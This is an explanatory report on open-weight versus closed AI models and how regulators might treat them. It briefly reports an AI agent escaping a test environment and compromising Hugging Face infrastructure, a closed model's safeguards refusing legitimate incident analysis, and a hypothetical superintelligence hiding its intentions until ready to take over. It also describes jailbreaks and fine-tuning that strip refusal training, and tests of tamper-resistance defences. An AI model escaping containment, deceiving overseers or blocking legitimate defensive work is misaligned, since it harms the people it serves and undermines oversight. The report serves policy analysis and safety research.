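# Open-weight and closed AI models: should regulators treat open models as a defensive technology or a security risk?

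## Open-weight models, closed models and the choice before regulators

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text, code or images. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software connect to the model.

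Governments must decide which rules apply when a developer publishes a model's weights. The question is hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A hospital's security team can download such a model to look for holes in the hospital's systems, but a criminal can download it too. Some people therefore want regulators to exempt and support open-weight models as a defensive technology, while others want regulators to test or restrict them as a security risk.

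### What downloaded weights allow

Training a frontier model takes enormous resources and produces the model's weights. The weights hold what the model has learned, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), so anyone who has them can skip the training.

That person still needs hardware to run the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. One Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip for AI, holds 80 gigabytes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at eleven such chips, or eight if the user rounds each weight to a single byte. Eight chips cost about $200,000 at the time, not including servers and electricity. A smaller model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer. People who cannot buy the hardware for a large model can rent it by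 the hour from a cloud company.

Once the model is running, the user has more control over it than a service allows. The data stay on machines the user chose. The model changes only when the user changes it, whereas a company that sells access can alter or retire its model at will. Only the hardware limits how much the user can generate. The user can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples, which can add a skill or remove a behavior such as refusing certain requests. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they run it on their own servers and can turn customers away.

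A company can use an open-weight model without any commercial relationship with its developer, as Airbnb does. It runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese firm Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. Alibaba therefore has no Airbnb account to close and no billing records to show how much Airbnb uses the model. This arrangement gives Airbnb privacy, but it would also give privacy to a malicious user. Solaiman and colleagues list the difficulty of monitoring among the risks of local hosting, alongside its benefits.

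### Why open weights are not open source

People often call these models "open source", which overstates what the developers have released. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into training data, weights and code. An open-weight release includes only the weights.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires much more than published weights. The developer must also publish the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but they must still describe them fully. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Few well-known models come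 close to meeting this definition. The software organisation Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the required account of the data.

In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped to build one of the open-source models, classifies Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as open source, and Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight only. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the groups because Nvidia releases much but not all of the training data. Open-source releases allow research that is impossible with weights alone. For example, scientists inserted new facts into OLMo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot them.

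Licences also differ. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which allows nearly everything, including resale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI requires firms that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to get a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold. Meta forbids certain uses of its Llama models. Lambert notes that courts have not tested much of this, and a prohibition may not stop anyone who already has the model file. Meta's terms ruled out military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users worked with its models anyway.

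A legal exemption for "open-source AI" would cover none of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's survey if a court used the Open Source Initiative's definition, and all sixteen if it read the term loosely. The weights matter most for misuse, because a person can run or fine-tune the model without the training data or training code.

### Between closed and open

Developers have more than two options for releasing a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged these options on a six-level scale, with examples from 2018 to 2022. The examples reflect each model's initial release, and some models became more open later.

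| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Smaller or limited versions first, more over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A page or app for entering requests | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
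| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

A developer can also limit a capable model to approved users, such as security teams, an approach called vetted access. This works reasonably well while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw permission. It works badly when users can download the model, since an approved user can pass the files on. Staged releases can fail in the same way. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them after 12 days.

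The middle of the scale is based on an idea called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as the developer offering a model's abilities through a controlled interface while keeping the power to enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut people off. The developer loses that power when a model moves from the API level to the downloadable level, which is why most proposed rules draw their line between those two levels.

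### The safeguards of a closed developer

In this debate, a safeguard is a measure against misuse. Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining requests, or rewards it for answers that human raters prefer, so that it tends to refuse harmful requests.

Most of the others sit around the model, on the developer's servers:

- Filters check each request or answer and block those that match a forbidden category.
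- Mandatory accounts tie requests to a user, and logs let staff look for patterns over weeks.
- Rate limits cap how much one user can generate.
- Staff can suspend an account, or change the model for every customer at once.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic automatically screens requests to its closed model, Claude, for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. People who download an open-weight model don't have to run such a screen. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but fine-tuning can remove it. If the developer discovers a problem, it can publish a corrected version, but the old copies will still work.

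Safeguards on closed models are imperfect too. Solaiman observes that people can attack a system even if they can only send it requests. Filters also depend on someone's judgement about what is harmful. The filter released with Stable Diffusion, for example, mainly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The best closed models outperform the best open-weight ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, combines nine evaluations into one index. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on this index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. The best models whose weights anyone could then download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it averaged about four months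 in 2026.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. American businesses use them anyway because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that open models, some of them Chinese, handle about a quarter of all AI use at the telecoms company AT&T, which expects that share to reach 80 percent. Any rule about open weights would therefore affect large businesses as well as hobbyists and researchers.

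### One skill, two uses

Export-control officials have long used "dual-use" to describe goods with both civilian and military applications. In debates about AI, the term usually describes something useful for both defense and attack. The clearest example is finding software flaws, which can then be fixed or exploited.

Suppose a model can find a spot in a program's code where the program accepts more data than it has room for. An intruder might be able to take over the machine by sending too much. The program's maintainer would use the model's finding to write a repair, while a criminal would use it to write an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to break in. Both need the model to find the flaw, so a developer who removed that skill to stop the criminal would also take it from the maintainer.

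Models from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, have appeared on both sides. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the break-in with a closed model, but its safeguards blocked the work. They then used an open-weight model from Z.ai, which also let them keep sensitive data on their own machines, as the American Action Forum recounts.

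Two months later the American developer Anthropic reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic put the model about level with Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this finding in a joint report with the House select committee on China, and adds that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove the safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in such a warning, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sells no models, also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

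A published security fix can help attackers, because comparing the code before and after the fix shows where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and the model used them to write working exploits for six releases of the browser.

### What "defensive" and "security risk" mean as policy

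Because the same skills serve defence and attack, a regulator cannot sort models into protective and dangerous ones by listing what they can do. The labels "defensive technology" and "security risk" make more sense as descriptions of what the state does with a model, and each covers several quite different policies.

Treating open-weight models as defensive can mean exempting them from a rule. For example, a law might require frontier developers to monitor their models for misuse and report incidents, but excuse those who publish weights on the grounds that they cannot see what users do. Protection from liability is separate and affects who pays after something goes wrong. If a thief uses a downloaded model to rob a bank, liability protection would stop the bank from suing the model's developer or make the suit harder to win. A developer exempt from a rule such as mandatory testing could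 still face that lawsuit.

Governments can also subsidize open-weight models. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay American developers when they deliver open-weight models that meet set criteria, and estimates that this would take tens of billions of dollars. The criteria include safety as well as performance, so developers who wanted the subsidy would have to accept some testing. Hedlin would also have some agencies prefer secure American open-weight models when they buy AI.

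Testing before release is also the mildest way to treat a model as a security risk. Evaluators measure how much the model would help with, say, a cyberattack, while the developer can still hold the weights back. The timing matters more for an open model because a developer can withdraw a closed one after release. But testing won't prevent a release unless somebody has decided which results would block it.

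Regulators can choose among limits on release that range from a delay, to access for vetted users only, to a ban on publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on a rigorous risk assessment, with wider access only where the developer can show it has the risks under control.

Limits on use leave the weights online but restrict who may run them, or for what purpose. The House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Such a limit would bind contractors and power companies, but it would not stop a criminal who has downloaded a copy. It addresses a different concern, that American firms will come to depend on models whose behaviour a foreign developer shaped.

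The same committees also call for a national initiative to build American open-weight models. They would subsidise or restrict open models depending on the developer's country.

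## The positions and the premises they rest on

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that officials in Washington discussed limits on Chinese models, while Beijing weighed export restrictions of its own. American technology companies responded with a public campaign for open weights. Within days, most of the large American developers had stated their positions.

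### The letter of July 24

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the first version of the campaign's open letter. It is dated July 24 and has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, the security company CrowdStrike and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI were not among them but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft coordinated the letter and that 235 companies had signed by August 2. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 names. These include Amazon, SpaceX and Intel, along with businesses that mostly use AI, such as DoorDash and Uber, but Anthropic never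 signed.

The signatories want governments to help startups and researchers get computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying of closed models.

Those who see open models as a defensive technology argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. In their view, outsiders who can examine a model can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as programmers do with open-source software. They concede that developers lose control of weights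 on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The letter's signatories discuss cyberattackers but no other attackers, and they don't mention biological weapons or China. They also don't say what evidence would make a restriction no longer premature, so a company could sign the letter and still support some testing before release.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial rules were the right response to abuses of distillation.

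Amodei has two worries about AI and national security, and he thinks a ban on Chinese open models would address neither. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it for military superiority or repression. Publishing the weights makes little difference to this risk, because the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

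His other worry is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will pursue goals nobody intended. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of this than closed ones, because developers can't easily safeguard, monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would achieve little, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

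Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate, because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

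He disputes the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He writes that a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against that virus would take years even in the best case. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions.

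Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails mandatory testing. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that Amodei supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers had to keep the weights of failing models private, mandatory testing could work as a ban on the most capable open models, even though Amodei opposes banning the whole category.

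### OpenAI's signature and its warning

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). OpenAI signed the letter a few days later. But in August, Brockman warned in *The Defender's Window* that a coming open-weight model would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name the model, but he linked to Zhipu's GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* points out.

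OpenAI gives its strongest cyber capabilities only to defenders it trusts. It also defends other developers' freedom to publish weights, while warning about the cyber skills those weights may contain. That defense and that warning are consistent if nobody can stop the skills from spreading. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI treats worldwide access to cyber-capable AI as almost certain and asks whether democracies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage. On this view, an open release shortens the time defenders have to prepare. Brockman advises companies to use that time and doesn't ask governments to stop the release.

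Brockman also thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, because models can learn to write more secure code and can help prove mathematically that software has certain security properties. He had ChatGPT inspect his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, then fixed them in an hour. But his site is simple, and a hospital with decades-old systems can't make changes that fast.

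People disagree less about whether defenders should have strong AI than about who must approve their access. In a joint letter on cyber defence, OpenAI and its co-signers ask frontier companies for "responsible model access" and urge leaders to give defenders cyber-capable AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before using their most capable models for this work, whereas defenders can use open-weight models without applying for access.

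### Huang, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Sacks

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had defended Chinese models before the letter, calling open models like Kimi "excellent" and saying the United States should embrace them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*, 2026). He then shared the letter in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). Three days later, Nvidia and other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open tools for securing AI systems. Nvidia contributed NOOA, a free framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit (Linux Foundation, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, 2026).

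Hugging Face drew its position from the July break-in, when closed models refused to help its staff. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure. Its chief executive, Delangue, argued more broadly to Fortune (2026) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, because attackers' AI agents ignore guardrails, and that open source is the quickest way to get those capabilities to small companies as well as large ones.

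EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trained the open-source model Pythia, later signed the letter. One of its researchers, Stella Biderman, had earlier signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". Research groups have a particular reason to want weights, because scientists can't study the inner workings of a model that they can only send questions to.

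David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. He wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, and argued that models would have to wait for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the rules the company supports often exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, also doubts that regulation must end competition, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000.

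### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore don't want society's safety to depend on developers training models well or on keeping models away from dangerous people. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it "must become central".

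Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the policy in more detail in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to deal with harm. Governments build it before a shock, such as the release of a dangerous open model or the theft of a closed one, to make harm less likely and less severe. Examples include early-warning systems and incentives for software developers to use AI to protect their code.

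They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can get powerful AI, including bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread, that costs keep falling, and that criminals can ignore a licensing rule. They also argue that restrictions would leave more applications dependent on the same few models. A flaw in one model would then expose every application built on it, as happened when worms spread across computers running Windows. For protection against biological weapons, they would rely on controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

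Most of this programme doesn't require open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor describe early-warning systems, research funding and legal protection for researchers as policies that will help however AI develops. They place open releases in a separate group. Open releases promote competition and make AI available to defenders, but they could make it harder to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend supporting open releases cautiously for now and preparing to change course. They also oppose restricting AI tools that find software flaws, but only as long as those tools favour defenders against cyberattacks.

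### What each party stands to gain

| Party | Interest |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | More available models mean more buyers for the chips that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic, both large customers, want to depend on Nvidia less. |
| Microsoft | It rents out cloud servers on which customers can run open or closed models. |
| OpenAI | It sells closed models and may want to keep the government from deciding which models companies can offer. Brockman's warning also recommends OpenAI's security products, though he says competitors' tools would do. |
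| Anthropic | It sells closed models, and free ones compete with them. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that was never his aim. |
| Hugging Face | Its business depends on developers publishing and using open models. |
| EleutherAI | It has no commercial model to protect, but its research needs access to weights. |
| Sacks | He is a venture capitalist, and venture firms back startups that regulation could slow down. |
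| Kapoor and colleagues | They published their views while launching a nonprofit whose research agenda includes resilience. |

Forlini suspects that most of the public statements are driven by business interests, alongside some genuine concern. OpenAI had a recent reason to fear government intervention. In June the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market over security concerns, and OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing its next model. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, so it benefits from cheaper ones, and its president welcomed the "price pressure" from China. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. But a company's interests don't determine whether it is right, since Nvidia, for example, would profit from open weights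 whether or not they helped defenders.

### Competition, power and customer control

Many people support open weights mainly for reasons other than security. The July signatories argue that open models lower prices, keep customers from becoming dependent on one provider and let organisations control their own data. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that a handful of closed developers could gain too much power and use it to shape rules that keep newcomers out. Alexander argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. Sacks calls frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running it takes so much computing. He thinks open weights solve only part of the problem, since open models need that computing too. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's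 Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, criticises both camps for not discussing the companies' own power. People often base their policy conclusions on these concerns. Someone who fears concentrated power enough may oppose restrictions even after accepting that open weights help some attackers.

### The two arguments as premises

The defensive argument has four premises:

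1. Attackers will have capable AI whatever a government does about open weights. The knowledge has spread, and many developers are outside any one country's laws.
2. Defenders need capable models that they can run themselves. A closed provider can refuse a request or suspend an account during an attack, and the defender must send it sensitive data.
3. Many inspectors find more flaws than a few do, both in AI models and in other software, and can help to fix them.
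4. When attackers and defenders have equal access to AI, defenders gain more.

Its supporters conclude that governments should leave developers free to publish weights, and should support open models.

The risk argument also has four:

1. Release is irreversible. Copies spread quickly, and it takes little expertise or money to make a model behave in ways its developer didn't intend, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*
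2. Releasing a sufficiently capable model adds real risk to what people could already do with other models and tools. This addition is the marginal risk.
3. For some harms, attack outpaces defence. Biological weapons are the usual example.
4. Rules can prevent a dangerous release, or delay it long enough to be useful.

Its supporters conclude that governments should test capable models before release and hold back those that are too dangerous.

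All eight premises are at least partly empirical. The two sides agree that developers can't recall published weights, but they dispute most of the other premises.

The premises that attackers will have capable AI anyway and that a release adds risk can both be true, but of different releases, depending on their timing. If an equally capable open model is already online, another one adds little risk. If a release makes a capability public six months before it would otherwise have spread, attackers get it six months earlier. Delaying a release helps only if defenders use the time, for example to fix their software.

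The claims about attack and defence may also be compatible, since the signatories write about cybersecurity while Amodei's example is biology. A regulator might accept that AI favours defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology. But a model's skills in both fields come in the same set of weights, so the regulator couldn't approve the release of one and forbid the other unless the developer had found a way to separate them.

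Defenders would have less need for their own models if closed developers approved security teams quickly and closed models stopped refusing legitimate work. The claim about many inspectors relies on a comparison with open-source software. Programmers can read source code and correct a faulty line, but researchers can't read billions of weights that way and have to learn about a model largely through experiments.

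How well rules work depends on who has to obey them. An American law could stop Meta from publishing a model but would have less power over Moonshot, a Chinese company. Amodei accepts this when he says that testing must be global. Supporters of open weights use the same fact to argue that attackers will get capable AI regardless.

### Positions between the extremes

Gold (2026) takes the most open position in *An open letter to Dario*, proposing that companies should have to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, but not of models they use only internally. He favors this because he expects it to slow AI development, a goal usually associated with supporters of restricting open models.

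The opposite extreme, a ban on all open weights, has few public defenders. Alexander couldn't find anyone who admitted to leading that side. He writes that some officials in the Trump administration lean against open weights because of China, and that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral.

Zhipu acted on premises from both arguments when it released GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company judged the model skilled enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to need safety tests, so it planned about two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners before publishing the weights. This delay makes sense to someone who accepts that release is irreversible but also thinks defenders should get the weights soon. Özcan and colleagues propose combining risk assessments with investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness. They thus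 accept that some releases should wait, without assuming that rules will stop every dangerous model.

Amodei accepts that open weights benefit customers and competition, but wants to use tests to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. OpenAI accepts that open releases can help attackers, but expects such capabilities to become widespread and focuses on preparing defenders. Kapoor and colleagues also expect this, and would extend the preparation well beyond computer systems to other parts of society.

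Alexander would wait to restrict open-weight models. He thinks open weights probably won't last, because criminals will use them and governments will then restrict them, but he expects the first harms to be small enough for governments to react in time. The median non-state bioterrorism attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and he expects AI to make such attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more so. He admits that AI might improve so fast that no small attack comes before a large one. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI trying to take over, since it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

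These positions differ both in what they predict and in what they require before a government acts. The July signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and Alexander would hold off until the first serious harm. Amodei wants developers to test for danger before anyone gets hurt. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement about how likely a disaster is, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept while they wait for that evidence.

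## What developers can no longer control after release

The argument that open models are a security risk starts from the premise that nobody can undo a release, and both sides accept that this is true of the files themselves. Permanent copies are a concern only if the model is dangerous, and they would be less worrying if its safeguards were permanent too. How strongly the premise supports restrictions therefore depends on which safeguards stay with the weights.

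### What stays on the developer's servers

Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 three protections, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026): a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, and Zhipu can't force anyone else who runs the model to use the screening or monitoring. The table compares what each common safeguard does before and after a download.

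| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Staff can look for patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Request filters | The developer blocks forbidden requests and answers | Absent unless the person running the model adds one |
| Account bans | The developer can cut a customer off | There is no account to close |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The copy keeps working |
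| Later patches | The developer can update the model for everyone | They reach only people who install the new version |
| Refusal training | Works, imperfectly | Works, imperfectly, until someone removes it |

Whoever runs a downloaded copy becomes responsible for access controls, logging and monitoring, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. A careful business can do this well. For example, Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A company could use it to check what staff or customers ask a downloaded model to do, but a criminal would leave it out. Patches have the same weakness, because most people who install a safer version never meant any harm.

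A developer's last chance to act on an open model comes before it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu planned to use its two-week delay to test and strengthen GLM-5.3's safety controls. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Zhipu's limits on access ended when it published the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can keep requiring users to register for their most cyber-capable models for as long as they offer them.

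The safeguards were still easy to bypass after the extra two weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. Part of the gap may also come from the filters around Claude.

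### What refusal training achieves

Refusal training is the only safeguard in the table that comes with the weights. In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI tested it on GLM-5.2, the previous Zhipu model, which refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch.

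The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers sent the model 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build an exploit step by step and stated no malicious purpose. Its training had apparently taught it to react to stated motives, which attackers have no reason to reveal.

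GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The testers ran the American models with their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2 without such filters, so these results compare filters as well as models.

CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only what people could get through prompts and left the refusal training in place. Users can remove that training cheaply. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calls it trivial for bad actors to subvert the safeguards of open-weight models. Transformer reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions without refusals, so many users don't have to remove the training themselves.

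Refusals are easy to remove because fine-tuning tends to change a model's behavior without erasing the knowledge in its weights. A little more fine-tuning can make that knowledge accessible again. Sometimes this happens by accident. For example, a company might weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on company documents for an ordinary purpose. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the change.

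A regulator who tests an open-weight model only as the developer ships it will underestimate what attackers can get from it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats misuse testing as especially important for open-weight models for this reason. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned one to be as dangerous as they could make it.

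### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make dangerous abilities hard to recover, so that an attacker who removes a model's refusals gains little. In a method called circuit breaking, they train an already trained model further on harmful and harmless examples. This training keeps the model's internal activity the same on the harmless examples but turns it in an unrelated direction on the harmful ones, which is meant to scramble the information the model would need for a harmful answer. In latent adversarial training, software disturbs the model's internal activity during training in whatever way best brings out the unwanted answer, and the model learns to avoid that answer anyway.

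Researchers measure resistance to tampering in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights after processing a small batch of examples. Papers on new defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. According to *TamperBench* (2026), even the best hold for only several hundred when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence. The paper introduces a shared toolkit for such tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. The inventors of a defence may test it only against attacks they had in mind when designing it.

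Resisting several hundred steps of fine-tuning is very little protection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power and skill to run more. In the paper's experiments, circuit breaking failed quickly even against fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, though it reduced the model's general ability only slightly. A rival method called TAR was worse on both counts. Earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

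### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom work at EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, suspected that these defences fail because they come too late. Once a model has learned something, later training mostly hides it. They instead removed dual-use biology from the training data so that the model would never learn it.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). Their filter had two stages:

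1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90 percent of documents passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and decided which to drop.

The strictest version had no classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model.

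The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that biologists wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Models can often guess the answers to such questions. Always picking the longest of the four options scored 46 percent, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never showed the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

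They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of biology papers the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could resist. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the filtered knowledge.

The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so a serious attacker could easily use more computing power. O'Brien and colleagues concede this, but think attackers may run short of good training material. Creating WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to collect. A government weapons programme would presumably have such material already, so if O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering mainly hinders individuals and small groups.

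Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

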